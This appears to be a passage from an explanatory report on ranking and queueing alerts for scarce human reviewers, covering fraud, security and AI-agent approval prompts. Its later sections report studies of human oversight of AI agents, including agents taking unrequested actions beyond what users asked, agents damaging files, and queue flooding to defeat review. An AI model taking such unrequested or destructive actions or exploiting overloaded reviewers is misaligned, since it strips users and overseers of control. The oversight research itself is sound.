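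However, their ranking scores are not calibrated. A team could use such a score to choose its top 100 alerts, but not to judge whether the 100th was worth $20 of staff time. The team would also need something like its own randomised trial, in which it sends some alerts to review at random.

A review can also introduce errors. Gulati and Wunder studied spending extra computation on doubtful answers, which may correct a wrong answer, leave it wrong or make a right one wrong. The best policy is to rank answers by expected net improvement, which differs from the probability of error because some errors remain after a second attempt.

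### An experiment on review value

Park and colleagues tested the idea on answers from AI assistants. They built 720 answers from public datasets of financial questions and scientific claims, half of them correct and half containing a deliberate error. A reviewer could check 20% of them, or 144. One queue ranked answers by estimated risk of being wrong. The other ranked them by:

review value = risk × ease of repair × impact / cost of review

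The cost was 1 for every answer. The researchers set ease of repair and impact by hand for each type of error.

Both queues found almost as many wrong answers as possible. With 360 wrong answers and 144 reviews, at least 60% had to go unreviewed, and the actual shares were 60.5% for the risk queue and 60.0% for the review-value queue. A wrong answer counted as fixed only if someone reviewed it and the evidence contained a definite correction. By that measure, the risk queue led to about 43 repairs, leaving 88.1% of the errors, and the review-value queue led to about 102, leaving 71.6%.

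The gain was uneven across types of error:

| Type of error | Ease of repair | Impact | Ease × impact | Share left unreviewed | Repairable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 6.7% | 60 of 60 |
| Reversed direction | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 50% | 60 of 60 |
| Unsupported addition | 0.42 | 2 | 0.84 | 78.3% | 32 of 60 |
| Mismatched conclusion | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 62.5% | 0 of 120 |
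| Scope distortion | 0.09 | 2 | 0.18 | 100% | 0 of 60 |

A *scope distortion* is a claim broader than its evidence. The evidence may show that the claim goes too far without showing how to correct it, so the researchers rated these errors' ease of repair at only 0.09. Even an answer certain to contain one scored 0.18, the same as an answer with an 18% risk of a wrong number. The available reviews were used up before any scope distortions were reached.

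This is a serious weakness in the method, because the researchers' choice of one number excluded a whole class of errors from review. In a working system, nobody would then gain the experience needed to correct that number. The measure also doesn't count useful actions that reviewers might take without a definite correction, such as withdrawing the answer or adding a warning. The impact-weighted total of remaining errors was higher under the review-value queue (0.668) than under the risk queue (0.549).

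The test also favours the review-value queue, because the types with high ease of repair are largely the ones that the benchmark counts as repairable. Adding 0.2 to the two judgments behind each ease-of-repair figure removed the queue's advantage (0.888 against 0.881). Random changes of up to 0.3 in either direction had less effect, and the review-value queue still did better 84.3% of the time.

The experiment shows that two queues can catch the same number of errors but lead to very different numbers of repairs. A team that uses such a ranking should reserve some reviews for every type of alert, so that a mistaken estimate can't permanently exclude a type from review.

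### Ranking security incidents

Security teams often have neither a probability nor a cost for each incident. Many sort alerts by arrival time or by a label such as "high severity". *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites several surveys that describe severity alone as inadequate.

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes how a queue in Microsoft's Defender security software ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts. The software adds up points for each incident's features, such as the detectors that fired, the attack technique and any critical machines involved. Rare features get more points than common ones. Each repeat of a feature adds fewer points than the last, so in an incident of average length, ten occurrences count 2.5 times as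 much as one. Security researchers can multiply a feature's points by anything from 0.1 to 2, and mostly use this to lower the scores of noisy signals.

For the main test, experts reviewed the full incident queues of 1,000 organisations and chose the 20 incidents from each queue that deserved attention first. They considered urgency, business impact, signs of an active attack and whether someone had already contained it. They could not see any of the rankings under test. On average, 92.8% of the software's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. The overlap was 52.1% for sorting by severity, 46.7% for sorting by number of alerts, 13.7% for sorting by time and 9.5% for random choice.

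Without the researchers' multipliers, the software's figure was 79.3%, still far above the figure for ranking by severity. Security researchers set the multipliers and security researchers also made the reference rankings, so some of the 13 points the multipliers added may come from shared professional opinion.

Freitas and colleagues also examined 473,000 daily queues after launch. Analysts opened alert details 5.8% more often for the software's top ten than for the ten that severity order would have chosen. This is weaker evidence because the software had put its choices where analysts would see them first. Neither study measured the harm that the ranking prevented. The points aren't in dollars, so a manager can't use them to calculate the value of one more review.

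### Calibration among the alerts that reach reviewers

Ranking by expected loss depends on calibrated probabilities, especially for the top-ranked alerts. A model that is well calibrated overall can still be miscalibrated for those alerts.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 payments at 0.05, and 50 turn out to be fraudulent, as predicted. Of the 1,000 payments, 100 are for $10,000 each and the rest are small. Only one of the large payments is fraudulent. The score is calibrated for the whole set, but the expected loss on each large payment is $100, not the $500 calculated from the score. Ranking by the calculated loss selects the large payments, for which the score is five times too high.

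*Lost in the Funnel* (2026) reports this kind of problem in a working system that selects items for an auction. The gap between predicted and actual frequencies grew four- to fivefold between the model's output and the auction, with no change to the model. A correction fitted to the selected items cut this gap by 60–71%. *Calibrating the Predictions for Top-N Recommendations* (2024) found a similar pattern in recommendation software. After the usual calibration on all items, high predictions for the top-ranked items were still too high. The overall average did not show the full error because opposite errors among the other items partly offset it.

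A review team can check for this by comparing predicted and actual harm among the alerts it has reviewed, separately for large and small sums. The check leaves out unreviewed alerts because the team doesn't know most of their outcomes. Moderate errors may not change the ranking. In the original example, group B should go first only if group C's probability is more than five times too high.

### Harms without a price

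Some harms have no obvious dollar value, such as a leak of medical records or a missed case of terrorist financing. Managers can instead estimate how large the harm would have to be to change the ranking. With 100 reviews in the example, an alert needs an expected loss of about $500 to be reviewed. If there is a 1% chance that the alert reflects a leak of medical records, the leak would have to be at least as bad as losing $50,000. Managers who cannot agree on a dollar value for the leak might still agree that it is worse than that.

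Another approach is to grade harms, as Park and colleagues did on an impact scale of 1 to 3. These grades can safely be used to put harms in order, but multiplying them is risky. If the researchers had given mismatched conclusions an impact of 10 instead of 3, the product of ease and impact would have risen from 0.60 to 2.0, moving mismatched conclusions from fourth place to first. The scale provides no basis for choosing between 3 and 10. The experts in the Microsoft study avoided this arithmetic by ranking whole incidents directly, but people can't do that for thousands of alerts a day.

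### Many small victims or one large one

Expected loss counts every dollar equally, regardless of who loses it. When the team in the example spends its 100 reviews on groups A and C, nobody opens an alert in group B, and about 12 people a day lose $500 each. If the victims in C are large companies, losing $500 may hurt a person in B more than losing $10,000 hurts one of those companies.

The team could move 30 reviews from C to B. This would stop about six more small frauds a day but miss one or two more large ones, increasing net losses by $12,000. The team could also give more weight to money lost by people who can least afford it. At a weight of five, an alert in B would count as much as one in A or C. The choice of weight is a judgment the team has to make, though it can calculate how each option would change total losses.

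Small losses are sometimes part of one large scheme. Suppose 50 payments of $100 from different accounts all go to the same recipient, and there is a 20% chance that all of them are fraudulent. Each payment on its own has an expected loss of $20, just enough to cover the cost of a review. If one review can reveal the scheme and stop all 50 payments, it is worth $1,000, twice as much as reviewing any alert in A or C.

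## Cutoffs that move with the queue

A ranking puts the most valuable alert first, but it doesn't show how long the others will wait. Alerts keep arriving while reviewers are busy, and some lose their value within minutes. A team therefore has to decide how many alerts to let into the queue, as well as which one to review next.

### How long alerts wait

If five reviewers each handle an average of six alerts an hour, the team's *service rate* is 30 alerts an hour. The *arrival rate* is the number of alerts that join the queue each hour, and *utilisation* is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. With 24 arrivals an hour, utilisation is 80%.

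Alerts still have to wait at 80%, because they arrive in bunches and some reviews run long. The standard model, M/M/c, assumes that alerts arrive independently at random, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), and that *c* identical reviewers share one queue. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, a proposal for controlling AI agents, uses it to calculate how long agents' actions wait for human approval:

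average wait = *P* / (team's service rate − arrival rate)

*P* is the probability that a new alert finds every reviewer busy. To calculate it, let *a* be the arrival rate divided by one reviewer's service rate, which is 4 here. For five reviewers, the two parts of the formula are:

*X* = 1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + *a*³/3! + *a*⁴/4! = 34.3

*Y* = (*a*⁵/5!) / (1 − utilisation) = 42.7

*P* is *Y*/(*X* + *Y*), or 0.55. The average wait is 0.55/(30 − 24) hours, about 5.5 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for other arrival rates.

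| Alerts per hour | Utilisation | Average wait | Average number waiting | Share waiting over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 0.5 minutes | 0.1 | Under 0.1% |
| 24 | 80% | 5.5 minutes | 2 | 3% |
| 27 | 90% | 15 minutes | 7 | 17% |
| 28.5 | 95% | 35 minutes | 17 | 41% |
| 29.7 | 99% | 3 hours 15 minutes | 97 | 84% |

An increase of only 19% in arrivals raises utilisation from 80% to 95% and makes the wait six times as long. A sixth reviewer would cut the 35-minute wait to about 4 minutes. Raising the cutoff so that 24 alerts an hour joined the queue instead of 28.5 would shorten the wait nearly as much, but would leave 4.5 alerts an hour unreviewed.

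Under *Little's law*, the average number of alerts waiting in a stable queue equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait, so 28.5 alerts an hour and a wait of 0.585 hours give about 17 alerts. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and review times. If 30 alerts an hour pass through a queue and an average of 60 are waiting, the average wait is two hours.

Waits also depend on how much review times vary. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a classical formula for a single reviewer, in which the average wait is proportional to the average of the squared review time. If a reviewer at 80% utilisation spends exactly 10 minutes on every alert, the average wait is 20 minutes. If nine alerts in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 55, the average review still takes 10 minutes, but the average wait rises to 65 minutes.

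Reviewers can be overloaded for part of each day even when their average utilisation is below 100%. Suppose 36 alerts an hour arrive for half the day and 12 an hour for the other half. The average is still 24, but five reviewers fall behind by six alerts an hour in the busy half and end it with a backlog of 72.

Above 100% utilisation, the backlog grows without limit. With 33 arrivals an hour, the five reviewers fall behind by about 24 alerts in every eight-hour shift. Hiring may solve this only for a while. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a study of institutions such as patent offices and courts, proves that a workload growing at a compound rate eventually exceeds any capacity that grows linearly. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling an otherwise constant capacity delays the overload by 2.6 years.

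### Raising the cutoff as the backlog grows

The four-group example added a hypothetical fee to the cost of each review. In a queue, that fee represents the actual delay that one more alert causes.

Suppose 30 alerts are waiting for the five reviewers and 24 more arrive each hour. The queue shrinks by six an hour, so it will take five hours to clear. One extra alert uses two minutes of the team's time. Each of the 120 alerts that arrive before the queue clears then waits two minutes longer, four hours in total, and the extra alert itself waits an hour. If delaying a payment by an hour costs the bank $20, the extra alert causes $100 of delay. In general:

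fee = hourly cost of delay × number waiting / (service rate − arrival rate)

Adding the $20 cost of a review to the fee gives a cutoff of $120, so an alert from group B in the earlier example, worth $100, should not join the queue. If only 10 alerts were waiting, the fee would be about $33 and the cutoff $53, and the same alert should join. The formula ignores random variation. It also overstates the fee somewhat, because a higher cutoff reduces arrivals and the queue clears sooner.

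A *queue-dependent cutoff* rises as the backlog grows and falls as it clears. Wang and Rachev (2026) prove in *Operating Imperfect AI* that the best policy in their model has this form. The model minimises the combined cost of automated errors, reviews and delay, and assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. The cutoff rises because each additional alert in the queue adds at least as much future cost as the one before it.

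Their model also covers periods when the scoring model becomes less reliable, so that the same score means a greater risk. The score required for review should then fall if the added risk outweighs the added congestion. Suppose the true probability of harm doubles at every score while the longer queue raises the dollar cutoff from $120 to $200. An alert that seemed to be worth $110 is now worth $220, so it qualifies for review despite the higher dollar cutoff.

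A *mandatory review class* consists of alerts that the team must review or hold, whatever their rank or the workload. Wang and Rachev prove that if these alerts arrive faster on average, across good and bad periods, than reviewers can handle them, no cutoff can both meet this requirement and keep the queue finite. Suppose 20 mandatory alerts an hour arrive in normal periods and 60 an hour when the model is unreliable. If the model is unreliable 20% of the time, the average is 28 an hour, which five reviewers can just handle. If it is unreliable 30% of the time, the average is 32 an hour, which is more than they can handle.

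A finite queue may still be too slow. In the first case, a five-hour bad period leaves about 150 mandatory alerts waiting, and the whole team would need another five hours to clear them even if nothing else arrived.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) proposes a cutoff that needs no forecast of arrivals. An algorithm can keep or remove a social media post without human help, so the loss that a review could avoid is the expected loss from the better of those two choices. The algorithm sends a post to reviewers only if this loss, multiplied by a fixed weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. Compared with an ideal plan limited by the same capacity, the policy's average shortfall grows with the square root of the longest time for which a post matters. If the algorithm instead decides every post itself, or sends every post to reviewers, the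 shortfall can grow in direct proportion to that time.

A rising cutoff can leave more risk unreviewed at the worst moment. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, reviewers check an AI-written draft only if its probability of error exceeds:

cost of reviewer time / (effectiveness of review × loss from a missed error)

When the queue is longer, each check delays more work, so a draft needs a higher probability of error to justify one. In one calculation, a larger share of risky drafts lengthened the queue enough to raise this cutoff from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 20% chance of error would get a check under the first cutoff but not the second. Raising the cutoff is rational, but as with a ranking during a surge, the added risk is easy to miss unless the manager also tracks the cutoff.

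### How long to spend on one alert, and which to take next

The backlog should also affect how long a reviewer investigates each alert. *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) analyses someone who runs a series of imperfect tests to identify a customer's type while other customers wait. The best policy is to keep testing while the estimated probability that the customer is of a given type stays within a range, and to decide once it leaves. Under some additional conditions, the range narrows as congestion grows and as more tests are completed.

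With no queue, a fraud reviewer might release a payment when the estimated chance of fraud is below 5%, refuse it above 90% and keep investigating in between. With a long queue, the cutoffs might be 15% and 70%, so the reviewer would decide sooner and make more mistakes. People don't follow such rules reliably. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, a laboratory study, found biases in when people stopped testing. Reviewers may also become slower or less accurate under a heavy workload.

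If the team will eventually review every alert in the queue, the order matters only because of delay. Suppose alert X costs $30 for each hour it waits and takes 30 minutes to review, while alert Y costs $20 an hour and takes 10 minutes. Reviewing X first makes Y wait 30 minutes, which costs $10, while reviewing Y first makes X wait 10 minutes, which costs $5. Y should therefore go first, even though each hour of waiting costs more for X.

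The general rule is to review next the alert with the highest hourly cost of delay divided by review time. Operations researchers call this the *cμ rule*, where *c* is the hourly cost of delay and *μ* is the service rate, or one divided by review time. Swapping any two neighbouring alerts that break the rule lowers the total cost of delay.

This order can differ from the ranking by loss prevented per minute, which is used to choose alerts when some will never be reviewed. A large transfer that has already gone to an account the bank has frozen may be well worth investigating, but delaying the review until tomorrow does little harm. A smaller payment that will leave the bank in 20 minutes should be reviewed first.

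The cμ rule doesn't hold when alerts have deadlines, because the harm from delay no longer grows at a steady rate. Reviewing an alert may be as useful after 29 minutes as it was at the start, but useless after 30. Reviewers have to consider which alerts they can finish in time, and a review that will end after the deadline may not be worth starting.

### An early adaptive cutoff for bank alerts

In 2020, Shen and Kurshan used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards that follow its choices, to adjust a bank's cutoff during the day. At the start of each hour, the software received the time, the value of fraud caught and missed, the share of the day's capacity already used and the current cutoff. It then chose one of 11 cutoffs, from 56 to 66 on the 99-point scale. The bank could process 500 alerts a day and dropped the rest.

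The reward for each hour was (*S* − *L*) × *H*, where *S* is the value of fraud caught, *L* is the value missed and *H* is the hour of the day. Shen and Kurshan multiplied by the hour so that the software wouldn't concentrate on the early hours. But this weighting makes a dollar saved in the last hour count 24 times as much as one saved in the first, and the bank doesn't prefer later savings.

They trained the software on card payments from March to September 2016 and tested it on the last three months of the year. The software used high cutoffs early in the day, lower ones during business hours and high ones again in the evening. By the end of December, the value of fraud caught minus fraud missed was $334,158, compared with $317,247 for the best fixed cutoff.

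Shen and Kurshan report an average improvement of 6% over each month's best fixed cutoff, but they divide the difference by the worst cutoff's savings. As a share of the best cutoff's savings, the gains at the end of each of the three months were 5.5%, 3.7% and 5.3%. That is still a fair result, because nobody could have known in advance which fixed cutoff would be best.

The experiment provides less evidence about teams under heavy pressure. The data contained only about 2,000 payments a day, so the team could process alerts on a quarter of them. Shen and Kurshan also didn't compare the software with a simple rule based on remaining capacity, which might have achieved much of the same gain.

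### PixSim: a simulated review team with deadlines

The September 2026 study of PixSim, the simulator of Brazil's instant payments, tests a cutoff that depends on the queue, with a much tighter review deadline. The bank's software can *pass* a payment, which then settles irreversibly, *block* it without human review, or raise an *alert* and hold it for an analyst. The hold lasts up to 30 minutes by day and 60 at night. If no analyst has decided by then, the payment settles.

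Zeimarani and colleagues compare four main policies:

- *Pass all* lets every payment through.
- The *hourly budget* rule raises alerts above a fixed cutoff, up to a maximum number per hour.
- The *threshold-and-block* rule raises alerts above one fixed cutoff and blocks payments above a second, higher one.
- The *queue-aware* rule raises its cutoff for alerts as the queue grows, but it never blocks a payment without review.

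Analysts take the oldest alert first. Because no public data were available, Zeimarani and colleagues assumed that analysts typically spend six minutes on an alert, stop 85% of the account takeovers they review in time but only 50% to 60% of other frauds, and wrongly refuse 3% of legitimate payments. All the results on team size depend on these figures.

Each simulation contains 1.08 million accounts. About 1,900 fraudulent payments by victims, worth some 3.25 million reais, fall within the 20 days that count towards the results. A *seed*, the starting number for the simulation's random choices, determines the accounts, payments and frauds. For the main comparison, the researchers ran every policy on the same 20 seeds (*paired seeds*), so a difference between two policies can't come from one of them facing easier frauds.

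The usual team of six analysts runs at about 80% utilisation under the threshold-and-block rule. The table shows what happened to victims' money with six analysts and with three.

| Outcome | Threshold-and-block, six analysts | Queue-aware, six analysts | Threshold-and-block, three analysts | Queue-aware, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the victim's payment | 56.5% | 51.6% | 24.4% | 40.2% |
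| Stopped at a later transfer | 23.0% | 16.3% | 27.4% | 16.1% |
| Recovered by other means | 8.5% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 12.3% |
| Lost | 12.1% | 22.1% | 32.0% | 31.4% |
| Alerts that expired | 2% | 1% | 77% | 12% |

With no intervention, victims lost 78.5% of the money. With six analysts, the threshold-and-block rule beat the queue-aware rule by 10 percentage points (95% interval 9.1 to 11.0). With three analysts, the two rules were not statistically distinguishable. Halving the team hurt the threshold-and-block rule more than the queue-aware rule on all 20 seeds, by an average of 10.6 points.

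With six analysts, the fixed-cutoff rule that beat the queue-aware rule could also block payments outright, which the queue-aware rule couldn't. The result therefore doesn't show that a fixed cutoff is better than a queue-dependent one. Zeimarani and colleagues attribute the advantage to blocking, which removes the most suspicious payments without using analyst time. The hourly budget rule, which has a fixed cutoff but can't block, lost 40.8% of victims' money with six analysts and 52.7% with three, far more than the queue-aware rule. A queue-dependent cutoff combined with blocking would be the natural next policy to test.

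Although losses were equal with three analysts, the queue-aware rule stopped 40.2% of the money at the victim's own payment, compared with 24.4% for threshold-and-block. Threshold-and-block caught up by stopping more of the money later, when criminals tried to move it on. Those later catches depend on every bank in the simulation using the same policy. A bank acting alone would be better off judging the rules by what they stop at the victim's own payment, where the queue-aware rule has a clear lead when analysts are scarce.

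A low expiry figure can also mislead. In PixSim, a payment that never triggers an alert settles just like one whose alert expires, so a policy could have no expired alerts simply by raising none. The queue-aware rule's low expiry figure is useful only because analysts reached the more suspicious payments in time.

Even so, a staff shortage alone doesn't explain the full 77%. Three analysts had roughly 1.6 times the work they could do, so about 40% of alerts would have expired even if they had used all their time well. One likely cause of the rest is that they took the oldest alert first. In an overloaded queue, this means analysts reach each alert when its hold has nearly run out, so they may not decide until after the payment has settled, when it is too late.

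Zeimarani and colleagues then tried teams of four and five on ten of the seeds. With four analysts, the queue-aware rule seemed to do better by 4.6 points. They had found this while exploring the data, so they decided what would count as confirmation before testing it on ten more seeds. The new difference was 1.7 points, with an interval from −1.6 to 5.1, which did not confirm the reversal. The results show that a smaller team removes the fixed rule's advantage, but not that the queue-aware rule then performs better.

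Changing the staff rota had a larger effect than choosing between these two rules. When analyst hours were spread evenly around the clock, 52% of the threshold-and-block rule's alerts expired. With the same model and total analyst hours, but with staffing matched to the daily pattern of payments, only 2% expired, and the share of money lost fell from about 27% to 12%. Under the queue-aware rule, the share lost fell less, from about 27% to 22%, because that rule was already adjusting to the busy hours.

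### When too many scores reach the ceiling

A queue-dependent cutoff works only if raising it removes some alerts. Zeimarani and colleagues added random noise to the fraud scores to test the policies with weaker models. As the noise increased, more scores were close to the maximum of 1. The queue-aware cutoff could go no higher than 0.999, so every payment scored above that became an alert, however long the queue was.

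At one noise level the model's AUROC was still 0.87, which many teams would consider good, but 99% of the queue-aware rule's alerts expired. Victims lost 74.6% of their money under that rule, little better than doing nothing. They lost 40.7% under a variant that ranked recent scores and raised alerts for a shrinking share of them. As in the earlier drift example, ranking limited the number of alerts even when the scores were inflated.

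However, the ranking variant did worse with accurate scores. With six analysts it lost 23.3%, compared with 22.1% for the original, and with three it lost 39.9%, compared with 31.4%. It also failed once the noise was strong enough. A team could use the score-based cutoff normally and add a hard limit on alerts per hour as a safeguard. The hourly budget rule, which has such a limit, deteriorated least as the noise increased.

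The threshold-and-block rule cost more when it failed. At the highest noise level, it blocked about 423,000 legitimate payments in 20 days. Zeimarani and colleagues put the harm from each wrongly refused payment at 50 reais plus 2% of the amount. On that basis, fraud losses and wrongful refusals together came to 7.8 times the amount victims stood to lose. Blocking saves analyst time when the highest scores are reliable, but faulty scores affect customers directly, with no reviewer to notice the fault.

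### What expiry should trigger

*Expiry* happens when an alert's deadline passes before anyone has reviewed it, so the system must apply a default. In PixSim, the payment settles, which Zeimarani and colleagues say the Brazilian rules require. Besanson proposes the opposite default for AI agents.

SARC (State, Action Space, Reward and Constraints) enforces its constraints in software while the agent runs, rather than relying on the agent to follow instructions. Each constraint that calls for human approval must include a time limit. In Besanson's example, an agent must wait for a manager to approve, refuse or change any purchase order of €50,000 or more. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the system denies the order and ends the run. Besanson argues that approving unanswered requests would remove human oversight exactly when reviewers are overloaded.

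Requests can expire even when the average wait is below the time limit. With the five reviewers from the start of this section at 80% utilisation, the average wait is 5.5 minutes, but about 20% of requests would still be waiting after Besanson's limit of 10 minutes. At 95% utilisation, about 68% would be. These figures assume that expired requests stay in the queue, so the real shares would be somewhat lower. More requests would time out while a reviewer was still deciding.

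Which default is better depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability of harm, *L* the loss if a harmful item goes through and *D* the damage from refusing a harmless one. Letting an expired item through costs *pL* on average, and refusing it costs (1 − *p*)*D*. Refusal is therefore better when:

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *L*)

With PixSim's assumed costs, wrongly refusing a 1,000-real payment does 70 reais of harm, so refusal is better if the probability of fraud is above about 6.5%. About 6% of the threshold-and-block rule's alerts were victims' payments in the runs where this was measured, which is close to that break-even point. Neither default is clearly right for every alert, and a bank free to choose could refuse the more suspicious payments and release the rest.

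A late purchase order usually does little damage, so denying it is sensible. But denying an agent's request to restart a failed server could be more dangerous than allowing it if other systems depend on that server. Whoever writes the rule should work out in advance which choice is safer for each type of action, because nobody will have time during an overload.

An attacker who floods the queue with alerts can exploit each default, getting a fraudulent payment through if expired payments settle or stopping legitimate work if the system denies expired actions. The system can't let an item in a mandatory review class through on expiry, so it has to deny the item or keep holding it.

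Whatever the default when a hold expires, the organisation should record expiry as a separate outcome. PixSim's log shows whether the score rule, an analyst or the expiry of the hold decided each payment. Without that record, a payment that settled because nobody reviewed it could be mistaken for one that an analyst had cleared, and anyone who later trained a model on those outcomes would use it as an example of a safe payment.

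When expiries rise, a manager should also check the rota, the scores and the size of the team. If the alerts come from AI agents, the organisation can also control how fast they arrive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers when the load exceeds a set limit.

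## How many reviews a person can do well

The queue calculations assumed that reviewers are equally accurate on busy and quiet days. A team can complete more reviews by spending less time on each alert, but its reviewers may then miss more of the harmful ones.

In the four-group example, suppose reviewers who do 100 reviews a day catch 90% of the harmful items they open. Ranking by expected loss then prevents $45,000 a day. Suppose a manager asks the same staff to do 180 reviews in the same hours, to cover all of groups A, B and C. If their catch rate falls to 60%, they prevent only $39,600. The extra reviews reduce losses only if the catch rate stays above about 68%.

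### Rare harms are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each was between searches in which about half the images contained a target and searches in which few did, most often 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change.

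To see how many misses this can cause, suppose a reviewer's impressions of how suspicious alerts are follow a bell curve. Harmful alerts average 2.5 standard deviations higher than harmless ones. If the reviewer flags alerts above the midpoint between the two averages, they miss 11% of harmful alerts and wrongly flag 11% of harmless ones. When only 2% of alerts are harmful, a much higher threshold minimizes the total number of mistakes. Mistakes then fall from 11% of all alerts to 1.5%, but the reviewer misses 62% of the harmful ones.

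That cutoff is too high if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. If it does 49 times as much harm, the halfway cutoff is best again.

Most of these experiments used letters, shapes or X-ray images, so the effect may differ for an investigator who reads account records and makes phone calls. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. They also found larger effects in smaller studies, a sign that publication bias may have inflated the average. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

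Ranking may reduce the problem because it usually makes harmful items more common among the alerts people open. In the four-group example, 3.5% of all alerts are harmful, compared with 5% to 23% of the top 100, depending on the ranking.

### Fatigue and workload

Wartime studies found that radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. Laboratory experiments have often found similar declines, but a very large study of hospital work did not.

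*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed breast scans from 1.07 million women, read by 360 experts in England. The share of cancers that experts found did not fall as they read 200 cases in a row without a break of 20 minutes or more. Their time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. In part of the data, two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both showed the same pattern, so easier cases at the end of a session can't explain the pattern.

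The study shows that fatigue does not always reduce detection, even after more than an hour of repetitive work. But these experts chose their own pace and breaks. Reviewers with a growing queue and a 30-minute deadline can't, so the study doesn't show that they would stay accurate.

The number of alerts may matter more than the total amount of work. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received about 1.27 million automated reminders over three and a half years. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more were repeats for the same patient. The number of visits they handled in a year made no clear difference.

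Ancker and colleagues also found no gradual decline in how often clinicians responded to newly introduced reminders. The study was an observational comparison of clinicians, and it measured how often they accepted reminders but not whether accepting them was the right decision.

There is less evidence on security analysts. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that often more than 95% of the alarms from intrusion detection systems are false, but that researchers had published few quantitative experiments on how analysts perform, partly because the work is so sensitive that professionals are hard to recruit.

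### How people answer AI agents' prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts, compared with 93% in an earlier Anthropic figure. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of proposed actions if 99% were safe. To measure how carefully people review, researchers need prompts that people should reject.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and the testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers who approved prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the drop.

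Anthropic's automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands and let 116 through. The testers caught only six of those 116, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it wanted people to adopt the automated check.

Users seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections probably reflect preferences about the work rather than safety concerns, but they suggest that people don't approve everything by reflex.

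Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people with no professional software background. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The study compared three designs:

| Design | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked |
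|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| Model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 66.8% | About 40% |

Participants who approved every action averaged about eight seconds per decision. Reducing the number of prompts did not make people more careful. In the model-filtered design, seven of the ten prompts were for unrequested actions, yet people approved slightly more of these actions than when they had 18 prompts.

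The third group could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and chose "ask" 81% of the time. Most of the unrequested actions that went ahead in this group did so because the participant approved them when asked. The approval rates are not directly comparable, because these participants saw a prompt only where they had chosen "ask".

Some approvals may also have been deliberate. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling.

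A prompt may also contain too little information for a careful decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of the reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

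Long-term use of automation could also reduce the number of reviews a person can do carefully. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who delegate work to agents gradually lose the skills they need to check it. This is a position paper that draws on other researchers' studies of automation, so it doesn't measure how quickly people who review agent actions lose those skills.

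### Assigning alerts to reviewers with limited time

*Learning to defer* refers to methods for deciding which cases a model should handle and which should go to a person. Simple versions send every case to whoever is most likely to be right, so the best reviewer may receive more cases than anyone could review.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) adds a limit on each reviewer's workload. In its system, DeCCaF, one model estimates the probability of fraud, and a second estimates how likely each reviewer is to judge each alert correctly. An optimiser then assigns the whole set of alerts to the reviewers and the fraud model to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's limit.

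Suppose two analysts can each take one alert, and errors on either alert cost the same:

| | Chance of judging alert X correctly | Chance of judging alert Y correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Analyst 2 | 90% | 60% |

Analyst 1 is better than analyst 2 at reviewing both alerts, X and Y. If X arrives first and goes to analyst 1, analyst 2 gets Y, and the expected number of correct decisions is 1.55. Giving X to analyst 2 and Y to analyst 1 raises that number to 1.80.

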